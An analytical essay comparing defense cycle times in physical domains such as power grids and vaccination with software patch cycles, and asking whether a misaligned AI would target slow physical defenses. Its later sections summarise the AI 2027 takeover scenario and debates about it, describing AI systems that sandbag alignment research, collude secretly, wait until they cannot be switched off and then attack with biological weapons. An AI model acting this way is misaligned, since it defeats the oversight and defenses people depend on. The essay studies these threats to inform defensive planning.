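# Defense cycle times in physical domains compared with software patch cycles

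## What a defense cycle consists of and which parts AI can speed up

A defense cycle is the time from noticing a threat or a loss to having the remedy working where it is needed. Its length varies widely by field. Software engineers can often write a patch, a change that removes a flaw, within days or weeks. A utility that loses a large power transformer may wait years for a replacement, and health services need months to years to vaccinate a population.

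AI has begun to speed up some of this work for both attackers and defenders. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) describes a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attack code for them without human guidance, while most defenders were still patching at human speed. Defenders can use such models too. In an AI-speed defense, AI systems do the finding, designing and deciding in minutes or hours.

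No AI system, however, can build an electrical transformer in minutes. This limit matters for the danger from a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such an AI might have several ways to do large-scale harm or gain power over people, and the most dangerous may be those where defense cannot run at AI speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes close to saying that they are. It argues that attackers have large advantages in biology and critical infrastructure, partly because cures take long to develop and would lag behind new threats. Others reply that physical delays also slow attackers, and that defenders can install protection in advance. A third view is that the important distinction is between designing a fix and installing it, in software as much as in hardware.

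### The steps

Almost any defense cycle breaks down into the same seven steps, though their lengths differ from case to case.

| Step | What the defender does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices the flaw, intrusion, outbreak or breakdown | Mostly mental, given sensors and records |
| Diagnose | Finds the cause and the systems it affects | Mostly mental, with some tests and site visits |
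| Design | Writes the patch, draws up the equipment, chooses the vaccine | Mental |
| Approve | Tests, certifies, pays for and authorizes the remedy | Institutional, with physical trials in some fields |
| Make | Produces enough of the remedy | Close to nothing for software, physical for everything else |
| Deliver | Brings the remedy to where it will work | A network transfer for software, transport for objects |
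| Install | Puts the remedy into each affected system and checks that it works | Institutional for software, physical and institutional for objects |

Software patches skip two of the slow steps because a copy costs nothing to make and little to send, but they still need approval and installation. Much of the installed base, meaning all the equipment or software of a kind already in use, belongs to organizations with their own reasons to wait. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, lists several of these reasons. An organization may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, update other programs that interact with it, or train its staff. Where human safety depends on the equipment, the manufacturer may require long testing and certification before an update is installed, and an owner who doesn't wait may lose the warranty.

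The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives rough durations for the steps in patching a critical flaw in a data center. Evaluation and obtaining the patch each take hours to days. Integration and testing take days to weeks, sometimes months. Change control, the internal process for approving changes to running systems, takes days to weeks, and deployment takes hours to days. The total is between 30 and 100 days, averaging about 60, and most of that time goes to testing and change control. These figures are practitioners' estimates, meant as illustration rather than measurement. AI can help with the testing, according to the paper, but it cannot negotiate a contract, retire an old accounting system or make a change board accept an operational risk. Times also vary widely between organizations. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026), a team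 that runs automated cloud software may patch in hours, while a factory may be unable to patch at all without stopping production.

Institutional delay can defeat a defense that has all the physical means it needs. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with a hijacking in February 2014, in which the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had taken the aircraft and was heading for Geneva. Detection was therefore immediate, but he landed at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss escort. Faster jets or faster analysis would not have helped, because the Swiss Air Force did not then fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

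### Prevention and restoration

Comparisons between software and hardware often mix up two kinds of defense cycle. A prevention cycle closes a weakness before anyone uses it. A restoration cycle brings back a lost function after damage. For example, patching software is prevention, while replacing a damaged transformer is restoration, so some of the difference in cycle time between them comes from the choice of tasks.

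Restoration in software can be very slow. Farhang and Grossklags examined the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of 5,856 data breach reports, and found one in which intruders entered the networks of Nortel, a telecommunications company, in 2000. According to the entry, the intrusion was discovered after four years and contained after ten, so containment took about six years from discovery. This is an extreme case, and only 59 of the hacking and malware entries gave a specific containment time, so it doesn't show how long containment usually takes.

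Some preventive measures in physical systems are very quick. A circuit breaker disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, an operator can unplug a machine from a network in minutes, and people can put on masks the day a warning comes. For software that nobody can patch yet, NIST similarly recommends switching off the vulnerable feature or isolating the machine behind a firewall. Such measures give defenders more time, but the protected system does less of its job. Standing protection, such as air filtration or a mechanical safety device, is in place before an attack and needs no response. All of its delay falls in the years before anyone needs it.

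It would be fairer to compare patching with, say, fitting a protective device in every substation of a grid, and to compare transformer replacement with rebuilding a company's computers after a destructive attack. The physical task is probably still slower in both pairs, because someone has to make and transport objects, but the gap may differ between the pairs.

### Amdahl's law

How much AI shortens a defense cycle depends on how much of the cycle is work that AI can do faster. This reasoning comes from computer design. IBM engineer Gene Amdahl (1967) argued against the hope that adding parallel processors would keep making computers faster. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, and that this work seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve it but could hardly do better, which would limit computers to five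 to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors they had. He concluded that effort put into the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part improved by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The law that now carries his name reads:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up.

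In two examples with invented figures, AI does mental work 10 times faster. A software repair takes 10 days, of which 8 are mental work. AI cuts those 8 days to 0.8 and the other 2 don't change, so the repair takes 2.8 days, a speedup of about 3.6. An order for a piece of heavy equipment takes 900 days, of which 45 are engineering. AI cuts the engineering to 4.5 days and the other 855 don't change, so the order takes 859.5 days, a speedup of about 1.05. Even if the engineering took no time, the order would still take 855 days.

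The equipment order takes 90 times as long as the software repair without AI and about 307 times as long with it. This underlies the worry about physical levers, because a technology that speeds up thinking and little else makes every field somewhat faster but widens the ratio between slow fields and fast ones. AI saves more days on the equipment order than on the software repair (40.5 against 7.2), but the defender still has to wait 859.5 days for the equipment.

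The result depends on p, which can be low for software too. If testing, approvals and waiting add 50 days to the hypothetical repair, for a total of 60, the same AI shortens it only to 52.8 days. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes a similar calculation for commercial aviation. If AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what holds the industry back, even a perfect AI would speed it up by only about 1.4 times, because people would still have to build prototypes, run physical tests, persuade regulators and replace fleets. He calls the analysis simplistic, and the 30 percent is a guess.

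Some mental work also falls outside p. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) proposes a stylized model of a task shared by people and AI, where decisions that need human judgment correspond to the sequential instructions in Amdahl's law. If 2 of the 8 mental days in the invented 10-day repair are spent on decisions that a person has to make, AI cuts the repair to 4.6 days instead of 2.8. The size of this human share, and how fast it shrinks as organizations trust AI systems with more decisions, matter a good deal for software but hardly at all for the 900-day order.

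Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps happen in sequence and that the task stays the same, but neither is always true. If engineers design the equipment while the order waits in the manufacturer's queue, faster engineering saves no time. Faster design may also produce a remedy that avoids the slow step, such as a change of settings that blocks an attack until the new part arrives. Amdahl himself acknowledged that computer engineers had overcome each earlier obstacle in turn.

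Volume also matters, because a defender runs many cycles at once. *Core Collapse*, a Cloud Security Alliance paper, gives the steady-state number of flaws open to attackers as ν/α, where ν is the rate at which exploitable flaws arrive and α is the rate at which defenders clear them. If AI doubles the inflow and defenders install patches no faster, the number of open flaws doubles. The paper reports an early sign of this from Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative in which organizations used Mythos to search for flaws. In the initial evaluation period, they patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws they found. Nobody has said how many of those flaws were exploitable or urgent, so the figure may overstate the danger. By contrast, Mozilla, which writes its own browser and releases it on a fast schedule, fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos reported in Firefox within a single version.

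### The exposure window

A long defense cycle does harm only if an attacker can act before it ends. The exposure window is the period in which an attacker can act and the defender's remedy is not yet working:

exposure window = defender's time − attacker's time

If the result is negative, the remedy came first and there is no window. In the data-center example from *Core Collapse*, attackers begin using a newly published flaw within 1 to 7 days and the average defender finishes patching it after 60, which leaves a window of 53 to 59 days.

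The attacker's time and the defender's time must be measured from the same event. Suppose a flaw becomes public on a Monday, an attacker has working code on Wednesday, a company's staff read the notice on Thursday, and their patch is in place on Friday of the following week. The window lasts nine days, from Wednesday to that Friday. If the company's time is counted from Thursday, when its defense cycle began, it comes to eight days, and subtracting the attacker's two gives a window of six. The error grows with the time a defender takes to notice a problem. Among the 150 breaches for which Farhang and Grossklags found an exact discovery time, discovery took 198 days on average, and victims noticed about a third within 60 days. Farhang and Grossklags consider the available data on timing insufficient, and the breaches date from 2016 or earlier.

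The subtraction also shows that a defender can gain by slowing the attacker down. Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, based what he calls time-based security on this idea. In his summary in Times Higher Education, a network counts as secure if its protection (P) holds for longer than the defender needs to detect an attack (D) and react to it (R), or P > D + R. Elsewhere he gives the example of a jewelry store whose alarm and police response together take 121 seconds. Robbers can use all of that time if the store has an ordinary window, but glass that withstands a hammer for three minutes would keep them out until the police arrive, with no need for a faster response.

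*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) mentions similar measures for defending computer networks, such as human approval for risky actions, limits on file transfer speeds, and account lock-outs. It adds that AI may not speed up attacks as much as expected, because many steps already run at machine speed. For example, encrypting a hard drive takes just as long when an AI gives the command.

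### Harm per day

Two exposure windows of equal length can lead to vastly different amounts of harm. *Core Collapse* expresses the extra risk as an integral, the sum of the additional risk at each moment from when the attacker can act until the remedy works. For windows of equal length, the total depends on whether harm per day stays constant, grows, or soon drops to zero.

Suppose a defender cuts a window from 60 days to 30, again with invented figures. If harm per day is constant, as when a factory stands idle, the cut halves the total. If harm per day doubles every five days, as in the early phase of an epidemic, the same cut prevents more than 98 percent of the harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on such growth when it warns that self-replicating pathogens amplify the damage before countermeasures arrive. The doubling stops as an epidemic runs out of people to infect, but the early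 weeks still have a disproportionate effect on the total. Harm can also rise late, as when a hospital on emergency generators loses little on the first day of a blackout and a great deal on the day the fuel runs out.

If harm per day halves every two days, nearly all of it occurs long before day 30, and the cut prevents almost none of it. Data theft tends to follow this pattern. Farhang and Grossklags found only five breaches with a specific figure for how long the thieves took to copy the data out. Four of these also had a specific discovery time, and in those four the thieves had finished between three days and about ten months before the victim noticed, so a quicker repair after discovery would not have recovered the data.

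A stock of ready remedies can substitute for a fast cycle. If the utility in the invented example keeps a spare that takes 30 days to move and connect, the 900-day lead time (from order to delivery, including the wait in the manufacturer's queue) no longer determines how long the outage lasts. Backup copies do the same for software. But a stock can run out, and a utility with three spares would wait the full 900 days to replace a fourth lost unit. This is why planners worry more about an attack on many targets at once than about a run of separate failures.

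### The offense-defense balance

Cycle times don't measure cost, for which the literature has a separate concept, the offense-defense balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced it in 1978 to judge how likely states were to go to war. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as the comparative investment each side needs to win. Other writers have used the term more broadly. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds it applied to money, the extent of damage, the power to coerce and inconvenience, and doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable. The narrow sense is the useful one here. It is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it, for a given attacker, defender and target.

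In this sense, the balance can favor the defender of something that takes years to replace, if a cheap barrier or a few spares make the attack pointless. It can also favor the attacker of something that takes an hour to patch. *Core Collapse* illustrates the second case. If a route into a network has three layers of defense and an intruder has a 10 percent chance of getting through each, the intruder succeeds one time in a thousand. If the network has a hundred such routes, the chance of getting through at least one rises to about 9.5 percent, assuming that the routes are independent, which they seldom are in practice. Because the attacker needs only one route to work, the defender has to pay for layers on all hundred.

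## The view that physical domains are the weak point

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that biology worries him more than any other field in which AI could help attackers, partly because a pathogen spreads on its own while people have to organize every step of the defense. He points out that defenders have to detect an outbreak and then vaccinate and treat large numbers of people. Unless they are extremely fast, much of the damage will be done before they can respond. Amodei wants more work on early detection, air purification, protective equipment and vaccines that developers can quickly adapt to a new agent. But he expects only limited help from such defenses until technology shifts the balance toward defense, and until then he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

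He worries less about cyberattacks, both because he sees "at least some hope" that defense could keep up with AI-driven attacks if people invest in it properly and because they are much less likely to kill people. He repeated the contrast in a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), writing that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage and the catastrophe could be much worse.

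This argument about biology doesn't automatically extend to other physical domains. A burnt-out transformer doesn't infect its neighbors, so the danger has to come from how long the repair takes. Software also has threats that spread by themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), recall that self-spreading malware completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The remedies differ, though, because a patch can travel over the same network as a computer worm, while a vaccine can't be sent over a network.

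### From human misuse to a misaligned AI

Amodei compares biology with cyberattacks in a section on human misuse, which assumes that AI systems do what people tell them. He worries that the few people with the skill to cause mass death rarely want to, and that AI could give this skill to people who do. That reasoning doesn't apply to a misaligned AI, which would already have the skill. The physical part of the argument still applies, since a pathogen spreads at the same rate whoever released it, but several other things must also be true for the argument to hold for a misaligned AI.

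The AI must have an aim that large-scale harm would serve. Amodei rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power, but thinks some could become persistently destructive. The AI must also be able to act in the physical world without a body. He answers that it could take control of existing robots, and that people already do many things for people they have never met. Finally, it must be able to keep running without whatever the attack destroys, which could include the industry that supplies its electricity and chips.

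Finally, other AI systems must fail to stop the misaligned one. In his section on autonomy, Amodei doubts that AI systems would reliably keep one another in check, partly because developers train them in similar ways, so they may all fail together. Even a small fraction of misaligned AIs, he adds, might exploit "offense-dominant technologies", in which attackers have the advantage, and good AIs would not always be able to defend against them. He doesn't say in that passage which technologies he means. If biology is one of them, defenders with equally capable AI would still be at a disadvantage, because AI could supply ideas for a defense but people would still have to be vaccinated.

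A misaligned AI would also weaken the defense Amodei relies on most. Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons and runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous outputs. These safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model that otherwise follows instructions. A model with a harmful aim of its own might not refuse, and might find ways to work where no classifier is running.

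Defenders may even depend on the misaligned AI for their defenses, a problem raised in the comments on Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs take over and attack humanity with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had replied that defensive technology could make such an attack far from certain to succeed. Abram Demski objected in the comments that the defensive technology in this scenario would itself come from AI, and that the AIs could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce poor versions. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, suggested that developers ask human experts for their own list of promising defenses and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that the developers would agree on which omissions were suspicious. Such an omission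 would probably matter more for physical defenses than for software, because defenders who discovered it late might need years to make up for it.

### The argument in premises

Put as a general claim about misaligned AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI speeds up mental work more than physical work. (Empirical)
2. Some remedies for physical harm consist mostly of work that is not mental. (Empirical)
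3. Some physical harms are mostly over before the remedy arrives. (Empirical)
4. The attacker chooses the target and prefers one where defense is weak. (Partly empirical, partly an assumption about the attacker's aims)
5. Therefore, as defenders use AI to harden software, the danger moves to the physical side. (Conclusion)

Amodei includes the difference in speed between mental and physical work in his definition of "powerful AI". Such a system would absorb information and act roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though the physical world or the software it interacts with might slow it down. He also expects AI to speed up robotics, so physical work would partly catch up if robots came to do most of the manufacturing and installation.

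Some of the time not spent on mental work is institutional delay. In his later essay, Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. He proposes that regulators prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some tests. Governments can shorten this kind of delay by changing their rules, but not the time a factory needs to produce the doses. The argument is therefore strongest where the physical work alone takes a long time.

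Biology offers the best support for the claim that harm can outpace its remedy. A 2025 report by Aveggio and colleagues for RAND, a research organization, found five broad asymmetries between attack and defense in biosecurity, according to the summary *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Four favor the attacker, and one barely favors the defender. One of the attacker's advantages is speed, because pathogens multiply exponentially while vaccines have to go through discovery, testing, approval and manufacture. The report is not specifically about AI, so the gap it describes doesn't depend on AI making attackers faster. A long blackout is a weaker example, because its harm continues until replacement equipment arrives.

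The assumption that attackers choose weak targets fits a misaligned AI better than it fits many people. Amodei considers the best objection to his worries about misuse to be that biological weapons may not appeal to the disturbed individuals whom AI could help. They might infect themselves, they could not easily select their victims, and they would need months of patience. An AI cannot catch a disease and is unlikely to lose patience. It might still choose badly if its destructiveness came from bizarre beliefs, which Amodei takes seriously as a possibility. It might also want control rather than deaths, in which case a hidden presence in many computers could serve it better than an epidemic.

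The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that AI will help defenders harden software faster than it helps attackers break in. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, considers this possible. Defenders can impose delays and obstacles on attackers, and they could gain more from AI than attackers do if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with new flaws and tactics. But CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

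The hope has some historical support. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years searched for software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became core tools of defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) likewise finds that publishing software flaws often favors defense. It warns against assuming the same about AI research, because the balance varies between fields and depends partly on whether adequate defenses are possible.

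However, flaws can remain unfixed after they are found, as the low patching rate in Project Glasswing's initial period suggests. If organizations don't install the fixes, attackers still have reason to target software, and the physical weakness adds to the digital one.

### Displacement

Better software defenses can shift the danger to physical domains and still reduce it overall. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of getting what it wants through computer networks and a 10 percent chance by physical means (both figures are invented). It would choose the networks. If defenders cut its chance there to 2 percent, it would switch to physical means, and its chance of success would fall from 20 to 10 percent. Further work on software would not reduce the danger any more unless physical defenses also improved.

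A stronger claim is that a defense can make some other attack more attractive. A 2026 essay on misconceptions about the offense-defense balance, published on the blog The Course Correct, argues for this using three imaginary countries. Countryland fears an invasion by Nationplace, which could attack for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend on defense. Countryland builds border walls that make the two costs equal. But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled contagious biological weapons and never used them for fear that the disease would come back across the border, and the walls remove that fear.

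The essay expresses these balances as ratios, with a ratio above one favoring defense. Because either Countryland or Nationplace might attack the other, the author multiplies the ratios for the two directions. The ratio for an attack by Countryland is 3:1. The ratio for an attack by Nationplace is 1:6 before the walls and 1:1 after them, so the combined ratio for the pair rises from 1:2 (3 × 1/6) to 3:1 (3 × 1). For the conflict with Stateground, the essay supposes a ratio of 1:50 once the walls are up. The geometric mean of the two conflicts is then √(3 × 1/50), or about 0.24, which is roughly 1:4. The walls therefore make Countryland safer from Nationplace but leave the system as a whole favoring attack.

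The author leaves open which average to use and suggests that it may make more sense to ask whether any single conflict strongly favors attack, because a rogue AI could exploit it. That seems the better measure when an attacker can choose its targets.

The example is limited evidence about software. The walls cause trouble because they protect Stateground from its own weapon, whereas better software at a bank doesn't protect an attacker in this way. However, Stateground needs walls for this protection, while a misaligned AI has it from the start because no pathogen can infect it directly.

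Another of the essay's examples is closer to software. Seizing half of Nationplace would cost Countryland three times as much as Nationplace would spend on defense. Seizing all of it would cost only as much as the defense, because Nationplace's small population could not cover the whole territory. If Nationplace makes the smaller attack somewhat harder, Countryland may try the larger one. Similarly, an AI that could no longer gain control quietly through computers might try something more destructive, which would be less likely to succeed but could have a higher expected harm. The essay still supports defensive technology, but it proposes judging each defense by the conflicts it affects and putting more effort into alliances and other political means of preventing attacks.

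### Preparing in advance

All of this would matter much less if defenders installed standing protection before an attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that they will. In a July 2025 comment under Kokotajlo's post, he addressed people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI as long as progress is gradual. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He argued that even a first disaster may not be enough to make defenders prepare. Covid-19 led neither to a shutdown of gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, nor to massive investment in fast preemptive defenses.

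Other evidence points the same way as these two examples, which are too few to establish a rule. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe how societies could reduce the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread, using a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and putting them into practice. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They fear that AI will create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage will be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

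Even some inexpensive protections are missing. Amodei notes that no US federal rule requires DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for pathogens. In an MIT study he cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience over restrictions on AI companies, but they concede that government action on resilience has been underwhelming.

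Defensive work sometimes starts early. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI tools for finding flaws had spread. That example concerns software, but so does some of the neglect that worries Yudkowsky's side of the debate. His objection applies to any kind of defense, though it is stronger for fast-spreading physical harm, where a late start does the most damage.

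In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare, from learning that the leading AI systems have or will soon have a dangerous capability until that capability becomes widely available. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A protection is ready in time only if its prevention cycle fits within the buffer. A software update that takes 60 days would fit within either estimate, but a program to install air filters in a country's buildings might fit within neither.

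However, Toner's example of a change that might prove extremely difficult is overhauling cybersecurity at the companies that run critical infrastructure. Her suggestions for biology include stockpiles of protective equipment, which a government could build up fairly quickly, and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, which would probably take longer. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that software defenders could gain time and fail to use it, as China did with Covid-19. China largely kept the virus out for two years but used less potent vaccines than Western countries, with low uptake in part of the population.

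Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument, and the buffer would be less dependable in that case. It relies on attackers' AI systems lagging behind the most capable ones, but a misaligned AI could itself be one of the most capable. Defenders would then have to order any protection that takes years to install based on a forecast, before an AI had shown that it could carry out the attack.

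## The view that physical delay also binds the attacker

A misaligned AI would also face physical delays. If it needs factories, robots and power plants before it can do without people, defenders can use the same months or years to install protection. This argument needs separate evidence that attackers must spend time building and that defenders will use that time.

### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using its best model despite signs that the model is working against it. The model designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves the model's own aims and surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and directs the construction of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Also in 2028, it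 secretly agrees with its Chinese counterpart, also misaligned, that they will support each other against people. A public peace deal between the countries in 2029 then replaces both AIs with a joint successor called Consensus-1. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario's leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's economy and defenses stay roughly the same. This fits badly with the scenario's forecast that medicine will cure cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by the same year.

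The filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air, and the sensors would detect unfamiliar viruses early. Buterin guesses that these measures, together with prompt quarantine and stronger immune systems, could cut airborne disease transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. He agrees that many of his proposals look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But the scenario describes a world with far better technology, and he wants to see what happens when both sides have it.

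He doesn't expect defenders to win outright. A biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and his measures against disease don't cover some of the scenario's other weapons, such as mosquito-sized drones. He aims instead for deterrence, since an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attempt an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

The argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all. The leading AI must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defenses at once. And it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense.

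### Whether the attacker needs the time

The *AI 2027* scenario supports the claim that attackers also need time for physical work. About two and a half years pass between the arrival of an AI that surpasses people at everything and the attack, and most of that time is spent on construction. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, partly by comparison with a modern car factory, which produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. It adds that the economy could double much faster, since some plants and insects double within weeks.

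The AI spends most of the delay becoming independent of people rather than building the weapon. In December 2027 Agent-5 holds back from a coup because people could still "pull the plug", and Consensus-1 later waits because more power improves its chances. An AI that didn't care whether it survived could act much sooner. Physical delay therefore restrains an AI that wants to survive its attack, but offers little protection from one that only wants destruction.

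Institutional delay may also slow the defender more than the attacker. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments waive red tape in special economic zones for the AI's factories, while new medicines still have to pass the US drug regulator, which approves them faster than ever but still very slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, lists regulation and factory construction times among the bottlenecks that skeptics expect to slow automation. Governments could waive regulation for a builder who promises growth and weapons and keep it for everyone else.

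### Whether defenders would use it

A defense cycle begins when someone notices a threat. In *AI 2027*, defenders have two and a half years but never begin one, because hardly anyone notices the threat. The factories are in plain view, but people see them as a sign of prosperity, and trust grows with each week that passes without treachery. The few who remain suspicious have only circumstantial evidence.

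In the comments under his repost of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo grants that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a technology company with an aligned AI (one that shares people's aims) could install the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doubts that such a company would exist. In his view of the scenario, the leading companies are buying, merging with or crushing their competitors by 2028. He answers the charge of inconsistency in the same way, saying that the cures and other inventions do arrive, but almost all come from two groups of misaligned AIs working together.

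Buterin's point about the second-strongest AI concerns its capabilities, but the scenario's outcome depends on its goals. In the scenario, the Chinese AI, which is the second-strongest, understands exactly what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably make such a deal if no aligned one existed.

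Tom Davidson asked why the AIs would not make deals with people instead. A single faction that sided with humanity could expose all the others, and people can back their promises with legal institutions. AIs that plan to seize power would be breaking the law and lying, so they would have little reason to trust one another. Finnveden favors offering such deals but would not rely on them. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that people would make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also expects that people could no longer judge which faction was telling the truth once the AIs were sufficiently capable.

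### A six-month lead

Even if an aligned rival existed, Kokotajlo fears that it would lose if it were six months behind, perhaps because the stronger AI thought of a strategy the rival had missed or found a way to undermine its countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to set a company back by more than three months.

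Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, given that both an AI takeover and the rollout of broad physical infrastructure would take several years. His reply holds if

rival's lag + installation time ≤ attacker's preparation time

In the scenario, the attacker prepares for about 30 months, so a rival that is 6 months behind has 24 months to install its defenses. An 18-month installation program (an invented figure) would finish six months early, and a 30-month program would finish six months late. If the attacker needed only 12 months, the 18-month program would finish too late even if the rival were not behind. Davidson's conclusion therefore requires more than long delays on both sides, because installation must also be faster than the attacker's build-up by at least the length of the rival's lag. Buterin's comparison gives some reason to expect this, since fitting filters in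 buildings is a much smaller job than covering the land with factories.

The lead looks very different in physical and mental work. If two robot economies both double every year, a six-month head start makes the leader's about 1.4 times as large as the follower's. In *AI 2027*, however, the Agent-5 collective goes through the equivalent of a century of its own time in the first half of 2028. Davidson's reply addresses the physical lead, while both defeats that Kokotajlo imagines come from the mental one. A rival could install every filter on time and still face an attack that its designers had not considered.

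Abram Demski makes this point in the comments under Kokotajlo's post. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people can come up with, so it is little comfort that each known method might fail. AI 2027 likewise compares its task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The objection counts more against protection aimed at a single method than against the ability to switch the AI off, which keeps Agent-5 from attempting a coup in 2027 in the scenario.

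### Sabotage by the AI that does the defensive work

Demski also objects that misaligned AIs could withhold a crucial defense or build it badly. This objection would apply even if hundreds of companies were competing. Like Amodei, he expects companies to train their AIs in similar ways, so the AIs might all share the same faults.

The sabotage could be selective. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, deliberately underperforms only on the small fraction of alignment research that it expects would solve the problem or expose its scheming. Kokotajlo expects the same pattern in defensive work. A company and its AI could make a show of funding many promising projects while leaving out the few that would stop a takeover.

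Davidson proposed checking the AI's ideas against a list from human experts, and assumed that the company's employees would make the effort because they don't want to die. If the AI had left something out, they could also train it to stop withholding work. Kokotajlo supported his doubts with a comparison to OpenAI. He said outside experts could list the ten best ways for the company to guard against a concentration of power, and quite plausibly it would be doing none of them. Yet the public doesn't conclude that the company is evil, because there is no consensus that it should be doing these things.

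Finnveden thought the comparison understated the employees' power. A few nonprofits might achieve little against OpenAI, but a whole staff that wanted better defenses would be more like the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society pressing OpenAI together. Kokotajlo accepted that this would differ from the situation he had imagined, in which leaders trusted the AI and perhaps a few lower-level employees did not.

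The dispute thus comes down to whether the people in charge become suspicious in time, and the scenario suggests that evidence alone may not be enough. An older model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing badly on purpose. The company's oversight committee still votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

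Some defenses are much easier to sabotage than others. Filters already exist, and a technician can measure how many particles a filter removes without relying on an AI. Buterin also imagines a system that automatically turns the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for adjusting a person's immune system. People would have to trust the AI that wrote the instructions, and an error might not show until an attack. Demski's objection is therefore weakest against simple standing protection that people can test themselves, though a misaligned AI advising governments could still persuade them to delay buying it.

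### The three conditions

Buterin thinks physical security may or may not be under local control. Today some police forces are local and others have strong national command structures. Governments could all depend on one supplier, or they could choose locally developed and open-source technology. Kokotajlo accepts that the three conditions might prevent a sudden, complete victory for the AI, but thinks they would not keep it from winning a longer war. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

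Finnveden pointed out that local control was meant to prevent such an army from having a single commander. The US military could, for example, buy AI systems from several companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces so that they would survive OpenBrain's AIs being misaligned. He doesn't expect the country to do this, because it would slow the US down in the race with China and because US leaders would already have decided that the AIs were aligned.

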